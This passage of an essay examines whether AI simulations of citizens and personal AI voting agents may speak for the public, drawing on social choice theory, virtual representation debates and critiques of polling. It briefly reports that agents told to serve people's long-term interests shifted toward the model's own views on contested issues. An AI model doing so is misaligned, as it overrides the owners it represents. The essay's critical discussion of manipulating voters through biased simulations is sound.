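The rules also differ in how much a shared error affects them. Suppose the proxies are slightly too conservative, so that six residents who want a ban are counted as wanting to leave the street alone. Leaving it alone now wins the count of first choices, 41 to 34. The runoff and the pairwise comparison produce the same winners as before. As with the Borda count for the food charity, withstanding the error doesn't make their winners better choices.

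### Majorities that contradict one another

Majority answers to linked questions can contradict each other even when each question has only two possible answers. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. Suppose everyone in a city agrees that it should build a tram line if and only if it can afford the line and the line would reduce traffic. The residents fall into three equal groups.

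| | Affordable? | Reduces traffic? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | yes | yes | yes |
| Second group | yes | no | no |
| Third group | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each resident's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for building the tram and a majority rejects building it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that, for questions linked like these, no rule always gives complete and consistent collective answers if it accepts any consistent views from individuals, treats all individuals alike, and settles each question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question.

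If the city polls residents on the two reasons and draws the conclusion itself, it will build a tram that two thirds of them oppose. Polling them only on the tram would let it follow the majority, but leave it without an explanation that a majority accepts. Even a company that simulated the residents perfectly could support either decision by choosing which questions to report.

A simulation can match residents' real answers on each reason and still misjudge how many people accept both. If two thirds say yes to each reason, the share accepting both could be anywhere from one third, as in the table, to two thirds, if the same people say yes each time. A model that sorts people too neatly into supporters and opponents will tend towards the higher figure, and could put support for the tram at 67 percent when the truth is 33. Language models seem prone to this mistake, since attitudes among Park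 and colleagues' demographic twins were far more closely tied to ideology than among real people.

### One statement, a map or a set of statements

Organisers who don't need an immediate decision can report a range of views instead of a winner. Some systems, such as Habermolt, look for a single statement that the whole group can accept. Others map disagreement by sorting people into camps and showing what each believes, much as Polis grouped participants by opinion for Anthropic. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system between these two, which writes a small set of statements that represent each view roughly in proportion to its support.

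Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, so each should represent 20. A language model uses what people have written about the issue to write a statement that some group of 20 would all rate highly. The system assigns the statement to the 20 people predicted to like it most, then repeats the process with the other 80. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model wrote and predicted perfectly, no group of 20 or more people who agree would be ignored. They count a group as ignored if all its members would give some other statement at least a certain rating, but each would rate their own assigned statement below that level.

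They tested the system on abortion, using long written answers from 100 Americans. Three of the five statements it produced supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The last expressed discomfort with abortion but favored legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four of the 100 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

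The system accounts for only part of this result. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements, 78 of the 100 people were equally satisfied. The difference was clearer in the size of the largest group that would have preferred a statement from the other set, which was five people under the new system and nine under the simple prompt. Both are well below the 20 needed to count as ignored.

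Those five people gave the top rating to a statement that would make abortion a crime in every case, and the set did not include that statement. With five statements, the guarantee doesn't cover a group that small, but with twenty it would, because five people in a hundred would then be entitled to a statement. Whoever decides the number of statements therefore decides how large a minority must be to be guaranteed one. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), counts each statement's length toward a limit on the whole set, but organisers still have to choose that limit.

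Different people lose out under each approach. On the main street, a single statement that all 100 residents could accept might be that the street should be safe and pleasant, which would hide that 40 want to ban cars and 60 don't. A map would show that split, but if the software looked for only two camps, it would probably group the 25 who want a one-way street with the 35 who would leave it alone. With five proportional statements, two could go to the ban, one to leaving the street alone and one to the one-way scheme. The remaining 15 who would leave it alone and 5 who want it one-way would have to share the fifth. The council would still have to decide what to do with the street, and neither a map nor a set of statements would give a minority extra votes in that decision.

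For important uses, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the set of statements the system produces with the help of the model's predictions. Participants would also vote on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the system's set only if the votes showed that it ignored no large group.

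## Whether an accurate simulation may speak for the public

Even perfect proxies would have left the council with three defensible plans for its main street. But if it had also settled on a voting rule, it could have stopped asking residents anything. In his 1955 story "Franchise", Isaac Asimov imagined a country that had done so. Each election year, a supercomputer called Multivac picks one American as the voter of the year, who answers questions about things like the price of eggs. Multivac combines the answers with its store of data to calculate how everyone would have voted, then fills every elected office without anyone casting a ballot.

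*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces the story to Gallup's success in 1936 and to UNIVAC I, the computer that forecast Dwight Eisenhower's landslide in 1952. Morris sees the AI polls sold by companies such as Aaru as a step towards Multivac, although so far they replace only the interviews, not the election. If Multivac is always right, no citizen can complain that voters would have rejected the government, but it is less clear that citizens still govern themselves.

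### What accuracy would be good for

Cerina and Rouméas (2025), in *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling*, argue that AI election polls could be good for electoral democracy because they can predict votes in far finer detail than an ordinary poll can. They also respond to objections about privacy, autonomy, tactical voting and manipulation.

Greater accuracy makes the privacy objection more serious. Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, argue that someone with enough data about particular people can already infer many of their votes, so a secret ballot protects them less well from ostracism and punishment. Pollsters could publish results only for large groups, because a figure of 60 percent for a city reveals little about any resident, whereas 95 percent for a street of twenty voters reveals the views of nearly all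 of them. But whoever runs the model would still have the individual predictions.

The autonomy objection, that polls stop people from making up their own minds, seems weak because voters already learn what others think from neighbours and the news, usually less accurately. The complaint about tactical voting is not much stronger. Someone whose favourite candidate is running third may want to vote for her second choice to keep out the one she dislikes most, and she can do that sensibly only if she knows how the candidates rank. Parties have this information from private polls, and an accurate public forecast would give it to her too.

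The manipulation objection is harder to dismiss, because someone could bias a forecast to change how people vote, and voters can't tell which of several simulations is accurate until after the election. But even good answers to all four objections would justify only forecasts that inform an election in which people still vote, not Multivac.

The best argument for letting an accurate simulation speak for the public is that the present system leaves many people out. Suppose that 80 percent of the richer half of a town votes, compared with 40 percent of the poorer half. If 40 percent of the richer half and 65 percent of the poorer half support a new clinic, it loses the vote with 48 percent, although 52.5 percent of residents want it. An accurate simulation of every resident would show that most of them want the clinic.

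Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a similar case for personal agents in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). Ballots could have hundreds of items, with more options than yes and no, because an agent would read them all and ask its owner only when it was unsure. Poorer citizens, who vote less, and minorities who lose in every district could have a more equal say. They also suggest agents for children, animals and future generations, but these agents would have a different job. A simulation of future generations has no answers to match, so someone has to decide what is good for them.

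People may also choose not to vote, either in protest or because they are content to leave the matter to others who know more, and a ballot filled in for them overrides that choice. Majumdar and colleagues tested AI ballots for likely abstainers but do not advocate using them as a substitute for human voters. The simulated result for the clinic would still be useful, because it would give the council a good reason to ask the people who hadn't voted.

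### Virtual representation

Eighteenth-century Britain had a long argument about whether people can be represented by someone they didn't choose. In 1765 Parliament imposed a stamp tax on the American colonies, which elected none of its members. Thomas Whately, a Treasury official who had helped to draft the tax, defended it in *The Regulations Lately Made concerning the Colonies*. He pointed out that nine tenths of the people of Britain had no vote either, and that large towns such as Manchester sent no members of their own. He argued that every member was supposed to act for the whole nation, so the colonists, like most Britons, were "virtually represented" even though they had no actual representatives.

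Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, answered him the same year. Dulany argued that a member of Parliament who taxed the people of Manchester also taxed himself and his own voters, so their interests restrained him. A tax on Americans cost his voters nothing and might even reduce what they paid. James Otis of Massachusetts answered more bluntly that if Manchester had no representatives, it ought to have some. In October 1765 delegates from nine colonies declared that only people the colonists had chosen could represent them. Parliament repealed the tax the next year but insisted that it had the right to make laws for the colonies.

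A perfect simulation would meet Dulany's objection, because a simulated American in the House of Commons would have opposed the stamp tax just as a real one would. But it would not meet Otis's, since the colonists would still have had no part in choosing the simulation and no way to remove it if the ministry changed how it worked.

Edmund Burke, who had opposed taxing the American colonies, later defended virtual representation in some cases. In his 1792 letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe, he said it rested on "a communion of interests" between the people and those who act for them without being chosen. He thought it could be better than actual representation, since voters sometimes choose badly, but that it would not last long without some basis in actual representation. He was writing in favour of giving Irish Catholics the vote, and he thought the Protestant Irish Parliament did not represent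 them even virtually, because it did not share their interests.

Burke's conditions fit a simulation badly. A member of Parliament who votes for a tax has to pay it, but a model doesn't. Perfect accuracy could make up for this, because the model's answers about any tax would match the public's. But somebody would have to keep checking its accuracy, and the obvious way to do that is to survey the public.

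Some current proposals treat resemblance to the public as a qualification in itself. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes putting hypothetical decisions, such as whether to declare war, to a representative sample of the public and to several AI models. Government buyers would then favour the model whose conclusions and reasoning came closest to the public's. This might well be better than letting a company alone choose the model's values, but it would only be a way of choosing a tool, and officials would still have to answer for how they used it.

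Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, uses Hanna Pitkin's account of descriptive representation to explain how a group can resemble the public without being authorized by it or accountable to it. Defenders of descriptive representation have long compared an assembly to a map of the country, but a map only provides information and can't commit the country to anything. Farrell gives the example of citizens convened by an AI company to discuss how its models should behave. They may closely resemble the public, but the public didn't choose them, and they usually disband before anyone can complain to them. The company can also ignore what they say.

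One reply is that a public can authorise almost any procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists count choosing representatives by lottery as a form of authorisation. Jurors get their power by lottery, under a law that an elected parliament can change. A parliament could pass a similar law authorising a simulation, and some voters might welcome it. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons.

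This reply seems right but incomplete. Likeness alone doesn't authorise anyone, but a law can give a body authority because of its likeness to the public. Voters would then need real elections to choose a parliament that could repeal the law. Multivac's citizens no longer have such elections, so they couldn't withdraw their consent even if their great-grandparents had given it freely.

### Hypothetical consent

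In a 1973 essay on John Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Rawls had justified principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin's objection would also apply to someone who defended Multivac by arguing that the citizens consent to its choices because each of them would have voted that way.

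In his example, the owner of a painting doesn't know on Monday what it is worth and would have sold it for $100 if anyone had offered. On Tuesday he finds out that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday. The prediction about Monday is accurate, but it doesn't bind him. Holding people to a prediction denies them the chance to hesitate, bargain or refuse that they would have had before making a real promise.

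Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to other reasons. If most residents would vote for the clinic after thinking about it, the clinic probably serves their interests, and that is a reason to build it. But the council then has to weigh the simulation against other evidence about what would be good for the town, and can't use it to claim that an angry taxpayer agreed to the clinic.

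Predicted wishes may deserve more weight in medicine. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a tool that would use population data to infer which treatment an incapacitated patient would probably choose. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the case for fitting such predictions to the individual. Doctors have to act even when a patient is unconscious and can't answer, and a good prediction of what she would want is then better than a guess or their own preference.

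Most citizens could be asked for their views directly, but not about everything, as Dahl's arithmetic about speaking time shows. The case for using predictions is therefore stronger for the thousands of small decisions that no one would otherwise put to the public. For those decisions, the realistic alternative to a simulation is an official's guess. The food charity in Pittsburgh was in a similar position when it had to send out a hundred donations a day.

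### Why resemblance is a poor reason to defer

Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) raises a further problem about mini-publics of real citizens that also applies to simulated ones. Defenders of mini-publics often claim both that a random panel mirrors the population and that study and discussion improve its opinions. Lafont points out that these claims conflict, because panel members who have studied and discussed an issue no longer think as the population does.

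Suppose that 60 percent of a city opposes an incinerator. A random panel of 100 starts with 60 members against it, studies the evidence for a week and ends with 65 in favour. A resident who opposes the incinerator doesn't know whether the members who share her values ended up among the 65 or the 35, so she would be deferring blindly if she accepted the result because the panel was made up of people like her. In an election, she can at least choose a candidate whose aims she shares, and vote against that politician next time.

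Lafont would use the panel's conclusion to start a public debate instead. The members could explain what changed their minds, and other residents might be persuaded or might find a flaw in the reasoning. If the city adopts the conclusion without that debate, other residents must live under a decision whose reasons they have had no chance to accept.

A simulation that only copies current opinion avoids the conflict between mirroring opinion and improving it, but gives up the improvement. A simulated mini-public of the kind Leike proposed brings the conflict back, though it could also offer something a human panel can't. If every resident had an accurate digital twin, the woman who opposes the incinerator could look up what her twin had concluded after studying the evidence, and why.

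That would partly answer Lafont, because she would know where someone with her values ended up, and this might well make her think again. She could still reasonably want to read the evidence herself before accepting that she would have changed her mind. If she then agreed, she would have been persuaded by the reasons, which the twin had only pointed out.

### Losing fairly

In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali (2024) conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because some steps of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, and automating them loses that value even if the result is the same. Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise, and hold leaders to account.

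The other part concerns people who disagree deeply and have unequal power. They need a fair and transparent way to settle disputes, because some of them will lose whatever is decided. Accuracy alone doesn't provide this. The losing side in an election can watch the count and demand a recount, but under Multivac it has to trust the people who say the machine is accurate, who may belong to the winning side.

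Lechterman makes the opposite case by imagining an artificial ruler that makes better decisions than any elected government. People who value democracy only for its results would have to accept such a ruler. Others value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, but a machine that isn't a member of society wouldn't look down on anyone or claim privileges, so their objection may fail. He thinks the remaining objection is that people would feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, but he is unsure how much that should count against a large reduction in injustice.

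Multivac would be less alienating than Lechterman's ruler, since its choices match what the voters would have chosen. Alienation alone does seem a weak reason to refuse a hospital that would save lives. But his doubt about the equality objection assumes that no one owns the machine. Aaru's clients can't inspect its system. The few people who can change a simulated public have a power that no other citizen has, and they have it over everyone if the simulation makes binding decisions.

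### Opinions that form when someone asks

People often have no opinion on a subject until somebody raises it, so a simulation may have no existing opinion to match. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a research programme for online democracy, treats asking people for their preferences as partly a way of forming them, because people may not know beforehand what they want.

In *La opinion publica no existe* (1992), the Spanish text of a 1972 lecture, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu challenges three assumptions behind polls: that everyone can produce an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions deserve asking. He argues that these assumptions distort the results even when the pollster's method is rigorous, so neither better sampling nor a perfect simulation would help.

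Bourdieu's evidence on the last assumption was that French pollsters asked fewer than twenty questions about education between 1960 and May 1968, and more than two hundred in the few years after the student revolt. Parents and teachers presumably had views on schools before then, but most of the questions came when the government needed answers. A ministry with a free simulation could ask far more questions, but the ministry would still choose them.

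Herbert Blumer, an American sociologist, had criticized polls on different grounds in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948). Pollsters treat the public as a collection of separate individuals who all count equally. Blumer argued that, in practice, opinion forms through disputes among unions, firms, churches and other groups, and that a legislator wants to know who supports a view and how much they would do about it. He accepted that polls can predict elections, because an election does count individuals equally.

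Blumer's point can also be a good reason to want polls. Some groups have more influence than others because they have more money, and polls correct for that by counting everyone equally. But he was probably right about how opinions form. In *AI and democratic publics*, Farrell and Hahrie Han make the related criticism that AI engineers favour efficient ways of adding up beliefs people already have.

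A perfect simulation could predict the opinion a person would form if asked, even if they didn't have one yet, but that opinion could depend on how they were asked. Labour voters' answers to YouGov about a fictitious law depended on whether they had heard that some Conservatives wanted it repealed. A perfect simulation would reproduce both results, and it would also predict different ones after an hour of reading or a weekend of discussion. Each would be accurate, and whoever ran the simulation would choose which one to report as the public's view.

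Revel and Pénigaud draw the same conclusion about the collective will in general. They think it has no definite content apart from the procedures people use to find it. Polls and AI summaries can offer reasonable representations of it. They compare these to a compass, which helps people find a direction but doesn't settle the route. They see a danger in using them to make binding decisions or to justify political choices after the fact.

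Simulations also depend on real people continuing to form and express opinions outside them. The Ash Center essay on AI polling describes asking simulated agents whether the United States should intervene in Ukraine. Liberal agents mostly opposed intervention, comparing it to Iraq, and conservative agents supported it. That would have been a sensible guess in 2021, when the model's training data ended, but Russia's invasion in 2022 had reversed the pattern among real people. A newer model would have been trained on text that reflected the reversal, because people had argued about the war and pollsters had asked them about it. If governments stopped asking people for their views and citizens left the arguing to their agents, models would have less and less new evidence of public opinion to learn from.

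Schneier and Sanders raise a version of this worry about their own proposal. People work out what they think by learning and debating, and may lose the habit if agents do it for them. They may also come to believe what the agent says about their views. If an agent keeps telling its owner that she opposes the incinerator, it could persuade her and so make its claim accurate.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

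Publishing a simulation can have the same effect on a whole electorate. Suppose that 12 percent of voters will support a new party whatever happens, and another 18 percent will support it only if it looks able to win, which to them means polling at least 20 percent. If a forecaster publishes 12 percent, the second group stays away and the party gets 12 percent. If the forecaster publishes 30 percent, the second group joins in and the party gets 30 percent. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster decides the party's result by choosing which one to publish.

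Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that if voters react smoothly to a published forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after publication, so publishing a prediction need not make it wrong. His result also means that an accurate forecast may have changed how people voted, and where several forecasts would come true if published, accuracy can't determine which to publish.

Human polls also influence people, but they record what respondents said, and that record stays true however readers react. Their results can also differ from what everyone expected. A simulated poll may repeat the conventional expectation, and readers who see it in the news, as with the Axios story on maternal health, may mistake it for what their neighbours think.

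In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns and technology at Syracuse University, worried that political leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. Because leaders strongly influence which issues people think about, the shared picture of public opinion would then be based on something artificial. She added that human focus groups never captured opinion perfectly either. The size of this effect would be hard to measure, because researchers would need to know what people would have thought without the simulation.

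### From testing a question to making the decision

These objections matter much more for some uses of the result than for others. A researcher who tests a draft question on simulated respondents claims no authority over anyone. If the simulation misleads her, real respondents will still answer the final version.

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a political party may use simulated focus groups. It distinguishes between using them to see how people make sense of politics as they talk to one another and using them to choose between messages the party has already written. For the second purpose, the evidence a party needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

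| What the party is doing | Minimum that Novelli and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Narrowing down draft messages internally | Simulated voters, with or without data about real ones |
| Making limited choices that it can reverse | Simulated voters based on real data, preferably corrected by real people |
| Buying advertisements or targeting voters | Simulated voters corrected by real people, then tests on real voters before launch |
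| Learning how people form their views together | A live human group, whatever the stakes |

In an interview with Karpas, Novelli said that some decisions, such as whether to enter an alliance with another party, should never be based on a simulated group.

Much of this caution comes from the failings of current models, such as drifting out of character and producing too much agreement. Perfect accuracy would weaken the case for insisting on a live group, but other concerns would remain. Novelli and colleagues warn that party factions could keep commissioning simulations until one gives the answer they want. They also expect staff who rely on simulations to lose the skill of reading a real group, such as noticing that people are agreeing only out of politeness. Greater accuracy would also make some uses more harmful, including two that the researchers would ban: simulating a rival party's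 voters to design attacks on it, and working out which messages would keep particular groups from voting.

Voters can still reject a party that has relied on bad advice, but they have less protection when a government uses a simulation instead of a public consultation. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public bodies are increasingly using AI to anticipate reactions to policies such as climate laws and zoning reforms. This can be harmless if it helps officials prepare for a consultation. It is worse if it replaces one, because residents at a consultation can raise problems that the planners didn't ask about. Suppose that a simulation correctly predicts 58 percent support for building on a field, but the planners don't know that the field floods and so never asked about it. At a consultation, the woman who lives next to the field would have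 told them.

Simulations are hardest to justify for binding decisions, because a wrong answer takes effect without anyone having agreed to it and the losing side has no vote count to check. The three earlier uses all let real people overrule the simulation, although a published forecast can influence them first. This is why Novelli and colleagues would let simulations inform what a party tests but never what it finally endorses, and the same rule would suit a government.

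### Appointment, correction and withdrawal

A personal agent like those of Habermolt's users differs from Multivac in that its owner appoints it and can correct or dismiss it. These powers answer several of the objections. Unlike the American colonists, an owner who has chosen her agent has given real consent, as someone does by signing a power of attorney, although she agreed to the arrangement and not to each vote. She doesn't defer blindly if she can read the agent's reasons. And if agents cast separate ballots for their owners, officials can count them in public, as Lazar and Manuali's demand for transparency requires.

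The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jane Mansbridge's distinction between two ways to control a representative. One is to watch closely and punish mistakes. The other is to select someone who already wants what you want, which leaves less to punish, and then keep talking. The representative explains what she did, and both sides check whether they still agree. A very accurate agent would be an extreme case of the second. It would still owe its owner explanations, and an owner who never read them would have no way to notice that her own views had changed.

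The agent's owner would also have to tell it what sort of representative she wanted. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, agents told to serve people's long-term interests shifted towards the model's own views on contested issues. An owner can agree to that, but she should do so knowingly.

Even when a citizen agrees to let an AI agent vote for her, the arrangement can raise problems for other people. Britain and France let an absent voter appoint someone to vote for them, but they limit how many people one proxy may vote for. If ten million citizens each appoint an agent that runs on the same company's model, that company can shift ten million votes with an update, even though every citizen chose freely. Citizens who correct their own agents might still not notice a small change that affects all of them.

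Correction also takes time. Suppose an agent casts 100 votes a year and gets 95 right. To find the five mistakes, its owner would have to consider all 100 questions, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Schneier and Sanders propose that the agent ask her when it is unsure. If it asks about 15 votes, including four of the five it would have got wrong, she considers only those 15 questions and one wrong vote gets through. That seems a reasonable trade-off for someone who answers, but few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents.

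One safeguard would be to count an agent's vote only if its owner confirms it. This would meet Dworkin's objection and make people give each question they vote on at least a moment's thought. But it would also remove most of the benefit agents could bring to people who are now unheard, since those with little time or interest in politics would be the least likely to confirm. If votes count without confirmation, these people gain the most influence, but they are also the least likely to notice when an agent votes against their wishes.
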